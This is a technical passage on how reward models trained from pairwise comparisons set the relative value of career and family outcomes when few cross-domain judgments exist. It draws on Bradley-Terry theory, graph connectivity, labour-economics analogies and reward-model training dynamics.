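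An ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can also become harmful in another. Suppose a message to a relative is equally likely to lead to a visit or a phone call. Some data, such as expert demonstrations, reveal at most the average reward of sending the message, so they cannot distinguish the true rewards from a version that adds 5 to the visit and subtracts 5 from the call. If the chance of a visit later rises to 90%, the second version overrates the message by 4. When the new environment includes situations that the agent could not reach before, Skalse and colleagues expect the learned reward to depend mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies. A developer takes this risk by training a reward model on single answers and then using it to train an agent that manages a calendar.

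### Leaving the trade-offs to people

People could keep decisions between life domains for themselves. For example, a person can decide to spend the evening with family and ask the assistant only to arrange the visit. The assistant then compares only ways of arranging it, so the missing gap doesn't matter. This works well for a tool that carries out one chosen task at a time, and it requires no new data.

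It is harder to apply to an assistant with wider duties. When a colleague proposes a meeting at the time of a weekly family call, a scheduling assistant has to accept, decline or ask. An assistant that sorts messages has to put either the recruiter's or the sister's first. An assistant that offers three ideas for the evening has already rejected others. Even a follow-up question about the interview makes the person more likely to spend the evening on it. None of these looks like a decision about how much family is worth, so people may not notice anything to correct. The assistant could ask each time, but most people use a scheduling assistant to avoid such questions, and choosing which conflicts to ask about requires some idea of what is at stake.

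Developers also make such decisions before anyone uses the assistant. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that they use reward models to select training data from many prompts at once. If a reward model happens to give answers about family a lower constant than answers about careers, a filter that keeps the top 30% will discard more of the family answers, and the next model will learn from fewer good examples of family advice. Even a person who never lets the assistant weigh work against family would get advice from a model trained on that selection.

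## How many cross-domain judgments are enough

In the earlier example of seven career and family outcomes, the comparison graph becomes connected if one person says they would rather have weekly contact with their family than a promotion. Developers still can't use the resulting gap between the two domains, because the best-fitting difference is infinite when every answer linking them favors the same domain. They need some linking answers that favor career and some that favor family, and enough of them to keep chance errors small.

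### When one side always wins

In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford worked out when the Bradley-Terry model has finite best-fitting rewards. If we split the items into any two groups, each group must win at least one comparison against the other. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, credit Zermelo's work on chess with the same result and explain that the condition is necessary and sufficient. It fails if the two groups are never compared, as when nobody compares careers with families, or if the same group wins every comparison between them.

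We can check the condition by drawing an arrow from the winner to the loser for every answer. Finite rewards exist if we can travel from any item to any other by following the arrows.

Suppose 25 people compare weekly contact with the promotion and all choose weekly contact, perhaps because they feel strongly or because it seems the respectable answer. If weekly contact stood 2 units above the promotion, the chance of 25 such answers would be 4%. At 4 units it would be 64%, and at 6 units 94%. The fit keeps improving as the gap widens, so no size of gap fits best.

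An infinite gap also affects pairs that nobody compared. Single-domain answers put holiday-only contact 2 units below weekly contact, which still leaves it infinitely far above the promotion. The model therefore predicts that everyone would give up the promotion even for holiday-only contact. If just one person chose the promotion over holiday-only contact, the gap would become finite.

Large sets of items often fail Ford's condition, because a single item that never loses breaks it. *Grouped Sparse Paired Comparisons in the Bradley-Terry Model* (Yan, Xu and Yang, 2011) studies this in leagues whose teams mostly play within their own group. In American college football, for example, a team played about eight to eleven games within its conference and met at most three teams from outside it. The researchers simulated 101 competitors arranged in a row of about ten groups, where each competitor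 played one game against every other competitor in its own group and the neighbouring groups. When all competitors were equally strong, finite rewards existed in every run. The condition failed in 5% of runs when the strongest competitor stood 2.3 reward units above the weakest, in 41% at 3.5 units, and in 88% at 4.6 units.

### When a penalty supplies the number

In practice, a ridge penalty or a similar device usually keeps the gap finite. Suppose developers subtract λ/2 times the squared gap from the measure of fit, where the gap g is how far weekly contact stands above the promotion. With 25 unanimous answers, the program then looks for the g that maximises

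$$-25\,\log(1 + e^{-g}) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,g^2$$

At the maximum, the improvement in fit from a slightly larger gap equals the extra penalty:

$$\frac{25}{1 + e^{g}} = \lambda g$$

The answers are the same in every row of this table:

| How the developer keeps the gap finite | Estimated gap | Predicted share choosing weekly contact |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty with λ = 0.01 | 6.0 | 99.8% |
| Penalty with λ = 0.1 | 4.1 | 98% |
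| Penalty with λ = 1 | 2.3 | 91% |
| Upper limit of 5 on the gap | 5.0 | 99% |
| Firth's correction, which here adds half an answer to each side | 3.9 | 98% |

Li and Xu (2026) make the general point in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* that when answers are this one-sided, the size of the estimate depends mainly on the strength of the penalty. They add that a finite estimate does not show that the data were informative.

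The choice of penalty matters even though the predicted shares are close together, because the gap also determines predictions about other pairs. Suppose single-domain answers put running the company 3 units above the promotion. With λ at 1, weekly contact is 2.3 units above the promotion, and the model predicts that 67% of people would rather run the company than have weekly contact. With λ at 0.1, weekly contact is 4.1 units above the promotion, and the model predicts that 75% would choose weekly contact.

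More unanimous answers raise the estimate slowly. The estimate depends only on the ratio of answers to λ, so 250 unanimous answers with λ at 1 give the same estimate, 4.1, as 25 unanimous answers with λ at 0.1.

Unanimous answers do set a lower limit on the gap. If fewer than 89% of people preferred weekly contact, the chance that all 25 respondents would choose it would be less than 5%. We can therefore be fairly confident that weekly contact is at least 2.1 units above the promotion. That rules out a gap of 1, but not 2.3, 6 or 60.

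### How precisely a two-sided link measures the gap

When some people choose each option, the answers determine a finite gap, and we can work out how far it is likely to be from the truth. Let m people answer the linking question, and let p be the true chance of choosing weekly contact. The share who choose it varies from sample to sample with variance p(1−p)/m. The estimated gap is the log-odds of that share, and near p the log-odds change 1/(p(1−p)) times as fast as the share does. To get the variance of the gap, we multiply the share's variance by the square of this factor:

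$$\frac{p(1-p)}{m} \times \frac{1}{p^2(1-p)^2} = \frac{1}{m\,p(1-p)}$$

The square root of an estimate's variance is its standard error, the typical size of the chance error. About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value.

| True share choosing weekly contact | Standard error with 25 answers | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.2 | Chance that all 25 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
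| 50% | 0.40 | 100 | almost zero |
| 73% | 0.45 | 127 | 0.04% |
| 88% | 0.62 | 237 | 4% |
| 95% | 0.92 | 526 | 28% |
| 99% | 2.01 | 2,525 | 78% |

Each answer gives the most information about the gap when people are evenly divided. When 95% agree, it takes more than five times as many answers to reach the same precision, and 28% of samples of 25 contain no dissenting answer. The formula is only a rough guide in that case, because a sample with no dissent gives an infinite estimate, to which the formula does not apply. The same arithmetic holds when people choose between bundles, such as the promotion with monthly contact and the same job with weekly contact.

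The number of answers needed depends on the decision. In the example of the one free evening, the assistant gave interview preparation a reward of 1.2 and the family visit 0.8, so underestimating the gap by more than 0.4 would change its suggestion. Suppose these rewards are correct and people are evenly divided on the linking question. The assistant would then wrongly suggest the visit about 16% of the time with 25 answers and about 2% of the time with 100. If the two rewards differed by 2 units, 25 answers would be plenty.

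These figures assume independent answers. If five people each answer the question five times and repeat themselves, developers have closer to five independent answers than to 25.

### Why more answers within a domain do not help

When two domains are connected only through a chain of other comparisons, the variances of the links add. Suppose nobody compares careers directly with family life, but people compare careers with health, health with friendship, and friendship with family. Each link is one pair with 25 evenly divided answers, so it has a variance of 0.16. If we know all the single-domain differences exactly, the variance of the gap between careers and family is three times 0.16, or 0.48, and its standard error is 0.69. This chain needs 75 answers on each link, 225 in all, to match the precision of 25 answers to a direct question.

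Comparisons within a domain are also steps in the chain. To compare the same job with monthly contact, we go from the same job to the promotion, across the link to weekly contact, and then to monthly contact. Suppose 100 people answered each single-domain question, with 88% preferring the promotion to the same job and 73% preferring weekly to monthly contact. Those two steps have variances of 0.095 and 0.051. Adding the link's variance of 0.16 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.55. If 10,000 people had answered each single-domain question, the standard error would be 0.40, the same as for the link alone. Asking another 25 people the linking question would then reduce it to 0.29.

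A constant added to all the family rewards still cancels in every single-domain question. The best fit therefore makes the predicted share for the linking pair equal the observed share, whatever the single-domain answers are.

When several pairs link the same two domains, single-domain answers help developers combine the links, because they show how far apart the linked items are within each domain. But even if developers knew those distances exactly, the variance of the gap would be 1 divided by the sum of m p(1−p) over all the linking pairs. Four linking pairs with 25 evenly divided answers each would give a standard error of 0.20, the same as one pair with 100.

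### The comparison graph as an electrical circuit

Most comparison graphs are more complex than a simple chain. People may link careers to family through a direct question, through health, and through several other routes at once. Statisticians combine these routes using the mathematics of electrical circuits, which Han and colleagues explain in detail.

We can treat each compared pair as a wire with resistance 1/(m p(1−p)), where m is the number of answers and p is the probability that one item is preferred to the other. A pair with many evenly divided answers therefore has low resistance. If we send one unit of current in at one item and take it out at another, the voltage difference between them is their effective resistance. It measures how poorly the two items are connected, counting every route between them, and approximately equals the variance of their estimated reward difference.

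Resistances add along a chain, just as variances do. When routes run in parallel, we add their conductances, which are 1 divided by the resistances. Suppose people answer both the direct question, with a resistance of 0.16, and the three questions that go through health and friendship, with a total resistance of 0.48. The conductances are 6.25 and 2.08, so the effective resistance is 1/8.33, or 0.12. The 75 answers on the indirect route therefore reduce the standard error from 0.40 to 0.35, whereas another 75 answers to the direct question would have reduced it to 0.20.

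Adding comparisons never raises the effective resistance between two items, but it may leave it unchanged. For example, when only one pair links the domains, more comparisons within a single domain don't change the effective resistance between the two items in that pair.

While effective resistance describes one pair of items, the spectral gap describes the whole graph, and is low when some group of items is weakly connected to the rest. It does not measure the gap between two domains. To compute the spectral gap, we assign each item a number so that the numbers average zero. For each compared pair, we square the difference between the two numbers and multiply by m p(1−p). We then add up these products and divide by the sum of the squares of all the numbers. The spectral gap is the smallest result that any choice of numbers gives.

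Suppose 50 career items and 50 family items are joined by one pair with 25 evenly divided answers. If every career item is given the number 1 and every family item −1, pairs within a domain contribute nothing because their numbers are equal. The linking pair contributes its squared difference, 4, times its weight, 6.25, which is 25. The squares of all 100 numbers add up to 100, so the spectral gap is at most 25/100, or 0.25, however many single-domain answers people give.

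Bong and Rinaldo use the spectral gap to predict whether a planned set of comparisons will meet Ford's condition. If the gap is at least 2 log d (natural log) for d items, the chance of failure is at most 2/√d. For 100 items, a gap of about 9.2 limits the chance to at most 20%. For 10,000 items, about 18.4 limits it to at most 2%. The rule is cautious, since the two groups of 50 fall far short of it even though their 25 linking answers would almost never be unanimous if people are evenly divided.

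### What theory guarantees for large graphs

The variance formula is an approximation that works when there are few items and many answers about each linked pair. With thousands of items and only a few answers about most pairs, small errors might build up across the graph. In October 2026, Han and colleagues proved a limit on the total error for nearly any comparison graph:

$$\left|\text{estimated difference} - \text{true difference}\right| \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{R_{ij}\,\log n} \;+\; \frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda_2}$$

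Here R_ij is the effective resistance between items i and j, n is the number of items, and λ₂ is the spectral gap. The symbol ≲ means "at most a constant times". The limit holds for all pairs at once with probability at least 1 − 1/n², provided the true rewards stay within a fixed range and the spectral gap is large compared with (log n)².

The resistance term is the chance error described earlier, with a factor of log n because the limit has to hold for every pair. The spectral-gap term covers what the variance formula leaves out, since log-odds are not a straight-line function of the share of answers. Han and colleagues show that this term reflects a real error and not just a weakness of the proof. In their example, people never compare two of the items directly, but compare each of them L times with every other item. As the number of other items grows, the chance error in the difference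 between the two shrinks towards zero, but a bias of 3/(4L) remains. With 100 answers per pair and 10,000 items in between, the chance error is about 0.003 and the bias about 0.0075. Both are tiny here, but the bias is larger when people answer only a few questions about each pair, and adding thousands more routes between two domains would not remove it.

Earlier results covered fewer kinds of graph or needed stricter conditions. Simons and Yao proved in 1999 that the estimates become accurate as the number of items grows, if people compare every pair. In 2011, Yan and colleagues covered items that fall into groups, with many comparisons within groups and few between them. Work published in 2020 and 2022 allowed most pairs to be missing, but assumed that every pair was equally likely to be compared. Also in 2022, Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo used the spectral gap to bound the error, but the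 bound is weak when some items have many more comparisons than others. Chen used effective resistance in 2023, but with extra conditions that are hard to check for a given graph. The 2026 result doesn't need those conditions, and it doesn't require items to have similar numbers of comparisons.

In *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, Yang and Ma (2026) give a limit proportional to (log n)^1.5 divided by the square root of the graph's spectral gap, the only property of the graph it depends on. Unlike effective resistance, this limit is the same for every item, so it cannot show that careers are well placed relative to one another while their position relative to family is uncertain. But Yang and Ma also prove that the limit still holds if an adversary looks at the first answers and then chooses which further pairs people compare. Developers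 can therefore add linking questions after seeing early results without having to correct for doing so.

None of these theorems can be used to calculate how many answers are enough for a particular project, because they contain unspecified constants and must hold in the worst case. For the two groups of 50 items, the spectral-gap term is about 85 times a constant, so the result of Han and colleagues guarantees nothing. A direct calculation, however, puts the standard error of the gap between the groups at 0.40.

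The theorems are more useful for showing which comparisons matter. Han and colleagues also consider random graphs in which some pairs are much more likely to be compared than others. Their condition for accurate estimates depends only on the least likely pairs, which here are the cross-domain ones. With 500 career items and 500 family items, and the unknown constant set to one, meeting the condition would require comparing well over 5% of the 250,000 cross-domain pairs, or more than 12,000 pairs. That many comparisons would guarantee an accurate position for every item without relying on dense data within each domain. If single-domain answers already fix the positions within each domain, the gap between the domains is a single number, and the table of standard errors shows that a few hundred cross-domain answers can measure it well.

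### Thin links on an AI leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking users to compare two anonymous answers and fitting the Bradley-Terry model to their votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of 243 public models, the organisers had almost stopped showing 205, although they officially listed only 47 as retired. Users never compare a new model directly with a retired one, so the data can place the two on one scale only through chains of comparisons with other models.

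The researchers simulated the effect of sparse connections between models, using seven models with known strengths and 2,000 comparisons. When any two models could be compared, the fitted ranking matched the true one. When only certain pairs could be compared, the fitted ranking put the four weakest models in the wrong order. The simulation shows that removing models could make the leaderboard unreliable, but not that the real comparison graph had split into disconnected parts. Retired models' old results still connect them to other models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

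A second simulation suggests that connectivity is not enough. It compared four models on two kinds of task and changed the mix of tasks halfway through. Removing one model at that point changed the final ranking, even though its earlier comparisons still linked it to the others. Singh and colleagues compare this to sport. If Tom beats Susan at chess, and Susan beats Ronald at both chess and tennis, we can infer how Tom would do against Ronald at chess but not at tennis.

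Indirect comparisons between areas of life can also be misleading. People might compare a promotion with a pay rise by thinking about money, and a pay rise with a family holiday by thinking about enjoyment. Combining the two comparisons would give an estimate of how much people prefer the promotion to the holiday, or the reverse, but it might not match what they would choose if asked directly.

### Teachers and employers

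Economists have much more experience with thin links, because they use them to separate what a worker contributes to a wage from what the employer contributes. A company's wages may be high because it pays any given worker more or because it hires people who would earn well anywhere. The standard method treats the logarithm of a wage as the sum of a worker's part and a firm's part, and economists estimate the difference between two firms from people who move from one to the other. If nobody moves between firms 1 and 2, they can compare each with firm 3 and subtract, as Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2026) explain in *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects*. If no chain of movers connects two firms, economists cannot estimate the difference between them.

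Economists usually respond by keeping only the largest connected set of firms, which leaves out some small firms and their workers. Developers could do the same with life domains, but if they dropped family because few people compared it with work, an assistant that has to weigh the two would have no common scale for doing so.

Even when job moves connect two groups of firms, estimates of the difference between them can be very uncertain if only a few people have moved from one group to the other. Kline, Saggio and Sølvsten (2018), in *Leave-out estimation of variance components*, call this a bottleneck in the network of job moves. A few combinations of firm effects are then much harder to estimate than the rest, and the usual formulas for uncertainty may not apply. If two regions exchange only a handful of workers, the difference between their average firm effects is one such combination,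 no matter how many people change jobs within each region. Careers and families are a very similar case when few judgments compare one with the other.

A network can be connected, but too weakly for the usual standard errors to be accurate. Jochmans and Weidner (2016), in *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data*, measured how weak connections affect estimates of how much teachers improve pupils' reading scores. They linked two teachers in North Carolina if at least one pupil had studied with both. The largest connected set contained 11,945 of the 12,057 teachers, but its normalised spectral gap, which can range from 0 to 2 and is low for weakly connected networks, was only 0.0039. In a simple model of the test scores, the usual standard errors were on average about 40% smaller than the true ones. The same formulas were quite accurate for a better-connected network of occupations in Britain.

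Wages are already numbers, so even one worker moving between two firms gives a finite estimate of the difference between them, whereas a single choice gives an infinite estimate. Cross-domain judgments are therefore likely to need more data than job moves for the same precision.

Noisy links can also cause errors in the firm effects that make firms look more different from one another than they are, even in data on millions of workers. Bonhomme, Holzheu and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Should we Trust Estimates of Firm Effects and Worker Sorting?*, found a severe bias of this kind in data from the United States and several European countries. After they corrected for it, differences between firms explained less of the inequality in earnings. In a reward model covering many areas of life, errors in the gaps between areas could likewise make some seem far more important than others.

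Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa recommend removing a random part of the job movers and repeating the analysis to see whether the result changes. In German data, small samples suggested that high-wage workers were no more likely, or even less likely, to work at high-paying firms. The relationship became clearly positive as the researchers restored more of the data. Developers could do the same check by discarding half of their cross-domain answers and fitting the rewards again. If the gap between career and family rewards changes a lot, they need more cross-domain answers.

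## What reward models do where links are missing

A reward model that reads text scores every answer about careers and every answer about family, even if nobody has compared the two. If a model instead treats each outcome as a separate item, the gap between the domains comes from a penalty or some other software default. Texts share features, so if people preferred career answers that offered more money, a model that reads text will probably also give higher scores to family answers that mention money. Whether the resulting gap means anything depends on how much of what people value appears in both domains.

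### How shared features can fix the gap

Li and Xu study models in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. They show that comparisons can determine every weight even when the comparison graph is disconnected. One of their examples has four options in two unconnected pairs, described by two features. We can read the features as extra money and extra free time, each either present (1) or absent (0):

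| Option | Domain | Extra money | Extra free time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same job | Career | 0 | 0 |
| Better-paid job with shorter hours | Career | 1 | 1 |
| Living near relatives who babysit | Family | 0 | 1 |
| Sharing a house with relatives to save rent | Family | 1 | 0 |

People compare the two jobs with each other and the two family arrangements with each other. Suppose 95% choose the better job and 73% would rather save rent than have a babysitter nearby. The first result has log-odds of 3, so the weights on money and free time add up to 3. The second has log-odds of 1, so money's weight is 1 higher than free time's. The only weights that fit both are 2 for money and 1 for free time.

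The four rewards, in the order of the table, are therefore 0, 3, 1 and 2. The model predicts that 73% of people would choose the better job over the shared house, although nobody compared a job with a family arrangement.

The estimate can even look precise. With 100 answers to each question, the standard error of the difference between the same job and living near relatives is 0.26, which would take about 75 direct answers to match. But this standard error assumes that money and free time have the same weights in both domains and that nothing else matters. The weights may differ, because an hour away from work may not be worth the same as an hour away from the children.

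Li and Xu give a general test for whether the comparisons determine the weights. Make a table with one row for each option. Add a column for each component, with a 1 for every option in that component and a 0 for the others, and then a column for each feature. The comparisons determine all the weights if and only if

$$\text{rank}\,[\,C \;\; \Phi\,] = p + K$$

Here C is the component columns, Φ is the feature columns, p is the number of features and K is the number of components. The rank is the largest number of independent columns, meaning none can be made by rescaling and adding the others. In the example, all four columns are independent, so the rank is 4, which equals two features plus two components. If developers already know some relation between the weights, p falls accordingly. The test therefore fails if some change to the weights would raise every option in a component by the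 same amount, because no comparison could detect that change.

Li and Xu discuss a model that also gives each option its own score, to cover whatever the features leave out. With d options, the model has d − 1 free numbers once the necessary conventions are in place, so the test requires a rank of d − 1 + K. But the table has only d rows, so its rank cannot exceed d. This means K must be 1 and the graph must be connected. Shared features can therefore replace a missing link only if they account for the whole reward.

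### A feature that marks the domain

A third feature, which is 1 for both family arrangements and 0 for both jobs, raises the rank the test requires to 5. But its column is identical to the component column for family, so the rank stays at 4. Adding more jobs and family arrangements doesn't help, because the two columns remain identical.

The weight on this marker is the constant that the data leave free:

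| Weight on the family marker | Reward of the better job | Reward of the shared house | Predicted share choosing the better job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 27% |

All three versions predict the same answers to the two questions people were asked. People may well value living with relatives for reasons unrelated to rent or babysitting, in which case the true weight is above zero. Leaving out the marker fixes this weight at zero, but if the marker is included, there is no data to estimate the weight from.

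When their test fails, Li and Xu get a unique answer by setting the undetermined part of the weights to zero, which in this example makes the marker weight zero. This doesn't change the predictions for the pairs that people judged, but it amounts to assuming that family matters only through money and free time.

A language model represents a text as a list of thousands of numbers, called an embedding. An embedding usually makes it easy to tell what the text is about, so it contains something like the marker, though seldom as a clean 0 or 1. Some answers about family discuss family more than others do. The rank test may then succeed, but the comparisons that determine the gap are about something other than the gap.

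Suppose a feature for "focus on family" averages 1 in family answers and 0 in career answers, and two answers to the same family question typically differ by 0.1. If people choose the more family-focused answer 52.5% of the time, the log-odds are 0.1 and the feature's weight is 1. Family answers then score one unit higher than career answers on average, other things being equal. If people choose it 55% of the time, the gap doubles to two units, though the extra 2.5 percentage points could easily be chance. People were also only judging how much advice about family should dwell on family, not how much family is worth.

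### Why training does not move the marker

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, call the pretrained language model inside a reward model the backbone, and the linear final layer that turns the embedding into a score the reward head. The simplest case to analyse is one in which developers freeze the backbone and train only the head. Each training step on a pair then changes the head's weights by

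$$\Delta w = \eta\,(1 - P)\,\big(\phi(\text{chosen}) - \phi(\text{rejected})\big)$$

where φ is the embedding, η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and P is the probability that the model gave to the choice people made. A family marker is 1 for both answers in a family pair and 0 for both answers in a career pair. The difference is zero every time, so the marker's weight never moves. Only a pair with one answer from each domain would give it a training signal.

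The marker's weight therefore keeps its starting value, apart from the effect of weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Weight decay would eventually bring the marker's weight to zero, as in Li and Xu's convention, but real runs are too short for that. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained their larger models for 2,620 steps with a learning rate of at most 0.0000041 and a weight decay of 0.1. Those settings shrink a weight by at most about 0.1% over the whole run, assuming the standard form of weight decay. The marker therefore contributes nothing to the gap if the head started at zero, but if the head started with random weights, the gap keeps almost all of its random part.

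This random part can be substantial. If an embedding has 4,096 numbers, the starting weights have a typical size of 1/64, and career and family texts differ by 0.5 on average in each number, then the starting gap has a standard deviation of 0.5. The gaps in two runs with different random starts would typically differ by about 0.7, more than enough to change the suggestion in the free-evening example.

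The argument is exact for plain gradient descent, but most developers use Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately. If the marker is spread over many numbers in the embedding, its combined weight can drift under Adam, even though the comparisons contain no information about what that weight should be.

### Training the whole network

Developers usually train the backbone as well as the head, so the embeddings change during training. A feature that starts with the same value for two answers may later differ between them, so the argument about the marker no longer applies as it stands.

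Changing the prompt constant, which is added to every score for a prompt, doesn't affect how well a reward model fits comparisons between answers to that prompt, whatever the network's size or design. If career questions and family questions are different prompts, the model therefore fits such comparisons equally well with any gap between career scores and family scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device".

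The training procedure can still move the gap. Suppose people chose career answer a over career answer b. For a small step of gradient descent, calculus gives the change in the score of any other text z:

$$\Delta r(z) \approx \eta\,(1 - P)\,\big(S(z, a) - S(z, b)\big)$$

S(z, a) measures how much changes to the network that raise the score of a also raise the score of z. If a family answer is more similar to a than to b by this measure, its score goes up, even though neither a nor b has anything to do with family.

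A preference for warmth in career answers could raise the reward for family answers. Suppose people prefer a career answer that is 0.2 points warmer than another, with log-odds of 0.4. Each point of warmth then adds 2 units of reward. If family answers are on average 0.3 points warmer than career answers, warmth raises their average reward by 0.6 units more. The assistant would then suggest the family visit instead of interview preparation.

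The formula is standard mathematics, but nobody can yet use it to predict how the gap moves in a large network over thousands of steps. Researchers usually expect similar texts to get similar scores. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that if people prefer a to b, and b closely resembles c, a smooth network will tend to rank a above c. They also used simulated data with known rewards to test how well ordinary Bradley-Terry training recovers the sizes of differences. The learned differences between random pairs of items correlated with the true ones clearly better than chance. But the test items came from the same source as the training items, so the result concerns interpolation between similar items, and a promotion and a weekly visit to one's parents may have much less in common.

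Kaufmann and colleagues write that if people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, "cross-domain utility comparison is not grounded". They say that meaningful comparisons are possible only between items or features connected by similar comparisons in the training data, so shared features such as money and free time could still allow comparisons across domains. They make this point in a discussion of theory and did not test it experimentally. They say that their own method, which also uses the strength of each preference, has the same limitation.

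The gap may also come from the pretrained language model on which the reward model is built. Yang and colleagues argue that a reward model can inherit and amplify signals from this backbone that are unrelated to people's preferences, such as answer length or a flattering tone. A general association between family and pleasant language could carry over in the same way, although they did not study this.

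Their remedy divides the embedding into a part that determines the reward and a part that should not. A second reward head is trained to predict people's choices from the second part, and training removes whatever helps it do so. This check would miss a domain marker, because the marker is the same for both answers in a pair and so can't predict which one people choose. The method also penalises the first part for carrying information it doesn't need, which might remove the marker altogether. The gap would then depend on the remaining features, and the data would support it no better than before.

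Some theoretical guarantees for deep reward models avoid the problem because they cover only choices between answers to the same prompt. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on how much reward an AI loses by picking the answer that a learned reward model scores highest. The limit shrinks as people make more comparisons, and shrinks faster when most prompts have an answer that people clearly prefer. Luo and colleagues give the true reward a unique value by requiring the rewards of all answers to a prompt to sum to zero. This is the same kind of convention as in the example of cars and phones, and it is harmless here because it doesn't affect choices between answers to one prompt.

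### Measuring what the comparisons cover

The rank test gives only a yes or no. Pukdee and colleagues propose a graded measure, which they call connectivity. Take two reward models, f and g, and for each pair of answers compute how far they disagree about the difference in reward. Then compare their disagreement on the training pairs with their disagreement on the pairs that matter in use:

$$\lambda = \min_{f,\,g} \frac{\text{average over training pairs of } (\Delta f - \Delta g)^2}{\text{average over test pairs of } (\Delta f - \Delta g)^2}$$

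Δf and Δg are the differences in reward that f and g give for a pair. If λ is close to zero, there are two models that agree about nearly everything people judged but disagree about the test pairs, so the data cannot show which is right. When every outcome is a separate item and all test pairs are equally likely, λ is proportional to the spectral gap of the comparison graph.

In the example with money and free time, suppose the two models' weights differ by a for money and b for free time. The models disagree by a + b about the two jobs and by a − b about the two family arrangements, so their average squared disagreement on the training data is a² + b². If half of the test pairs differ only in money and half only in free time, the average on the test pairs is (a² + b²)/2, so λ is 2. If people had answered only the question about jobs, two models whose weights differ by a = 1 and b = −1 would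 agree on the training data but disagree on every test pair, so λ would be zero.

Allowing a wider range of models can only lower λ or leave it unchanged, because there are more candidates for f and g. Training the whole network therefore never gives a higher λ than training only a linear head on the same backbone. A trained network may still happen to give good answers where coverage is poor, since λ describes the worst case.

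Pukdee and colleagues tested the idea on simulated comparisons among 16 items whose true rewards came from a small neural network. They varied how the losing answers were chosen, from mostly very bad answers to mostly very good ones. Connectivity was highest, at about 4, when the losers were nearly a random selection, and it fell to 0.03 and 0.006 at the two extremes. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

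Accuracy also depends on the margin, the difference in reward between two answers. When the researchers spaced the true rewards evenly, so that no two answers were nearly tied, models trained on few comparisons became much more accurate. In another experiment, they chose the losing answers to maximize connectivity. This improved accuracy when margins were large but not when they were small, because small margins made the simulated choices nearly random.

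In the test on four public datasets described earlier, Pukdee and colleagues trained linear heads on the frozen embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. The test pairs came from UltraFeedback:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
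| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Better coverage plausibly explains why SHP beat the two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, despite its smaller margins. But the relationship between connectivity and performance is loose, since PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF and still did slightly better. The absolute values are also hard to interpret. By definition, λ equals 1 when training and test pairs come from the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback scored only 0.0009 on its own test pairs. The figures are probably useful only for comparing datasets.

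This evidence bears only indirectly on the gap between life domains, because both answers in every pair respond to the same prompt. If f and g differ only by a constant for each prompt, they agree on every training and test pair, and the measure does not detect the difference. A dataset could therefore have excellent connectivity but contain no information about how answers to career questions compare with answers to family questions.

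Pukdee and colleagues did not try test prompts that invite answers from both domains, such as a question about how to spend a free evening, but developers could adapt the measure by adding them. If the features include a domain marker, two models could agree on all the single-domain training pairs and disagree on the new test pairs, so λ would be zero.

### How scores vary between prompts

The best available evidence about reward levels comes from ordinary chatbot prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, hardly any of the variation in human ratings was between prompts, while the share for the six main reward models was between 34% and 64%. On the older HelpSteer dataset, the share was 26% for human ratings and between 45% and 65% for all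 18 released models they tested. Noise in the human ratings explains only part of that difference, since correcting for it raises the human share to between 32% and 42%.

Reward models thus add large constants to the scores for some prompts and not others, and these constants are somewhat related to quality. Across HelpSteer prompts, a model's average score correlated with the average human rating at between 0.40 and 0.58. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction and scored the answers again, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15, but the scores still clustered strongly by original prompt. That clustering can only have come from what the answers had in common, such as their subject or style. This suggests that in a comparison of careers with families, an answer's subject could move its score for reasons unrelated to how good people think the answer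 is.

The same study gives some evidence specifically about Bradley-Terry training. The researchers trained models on preference pairs from HelpSteer2 and used the models to select answers from many prompts. On a scale from 0 to 4, answers selected by the Bradley-Terry model had an average human rating 0.18 points lower than those selected by a model that had also learned each pair's average rating. The models also differed in how they ranked answers to the same prompt, which may explain some of the gap.

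Score levels may not carry over from one collection of prompts to another either. For each of the six main models, the researchers found the cut-off score that kept the top 30% of answers in one half of HelpSteer. The same cut-off kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but for five of the six models it kept 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2. The answers in HelpSteer2 came from different sources and may have been better, so it isn't clear how much of the increase is error.

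### Disagreement between reward models

If starting values help to set the gap, reward models trained on the same comparisons should disagree about it. Such models are already known to disagree in other ways. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on data like their training data. They disagreed much more on unfamiliar data, especially when their backbones came from pretraining runs with different random seeds. Two models with different pretraining seeds usually disagreed about which of 16 answers to a prompt was best. The disagreement tended to grow as developers trained a chatbot on one of the reward models, because the chatbot became tuned to that model's preferences.

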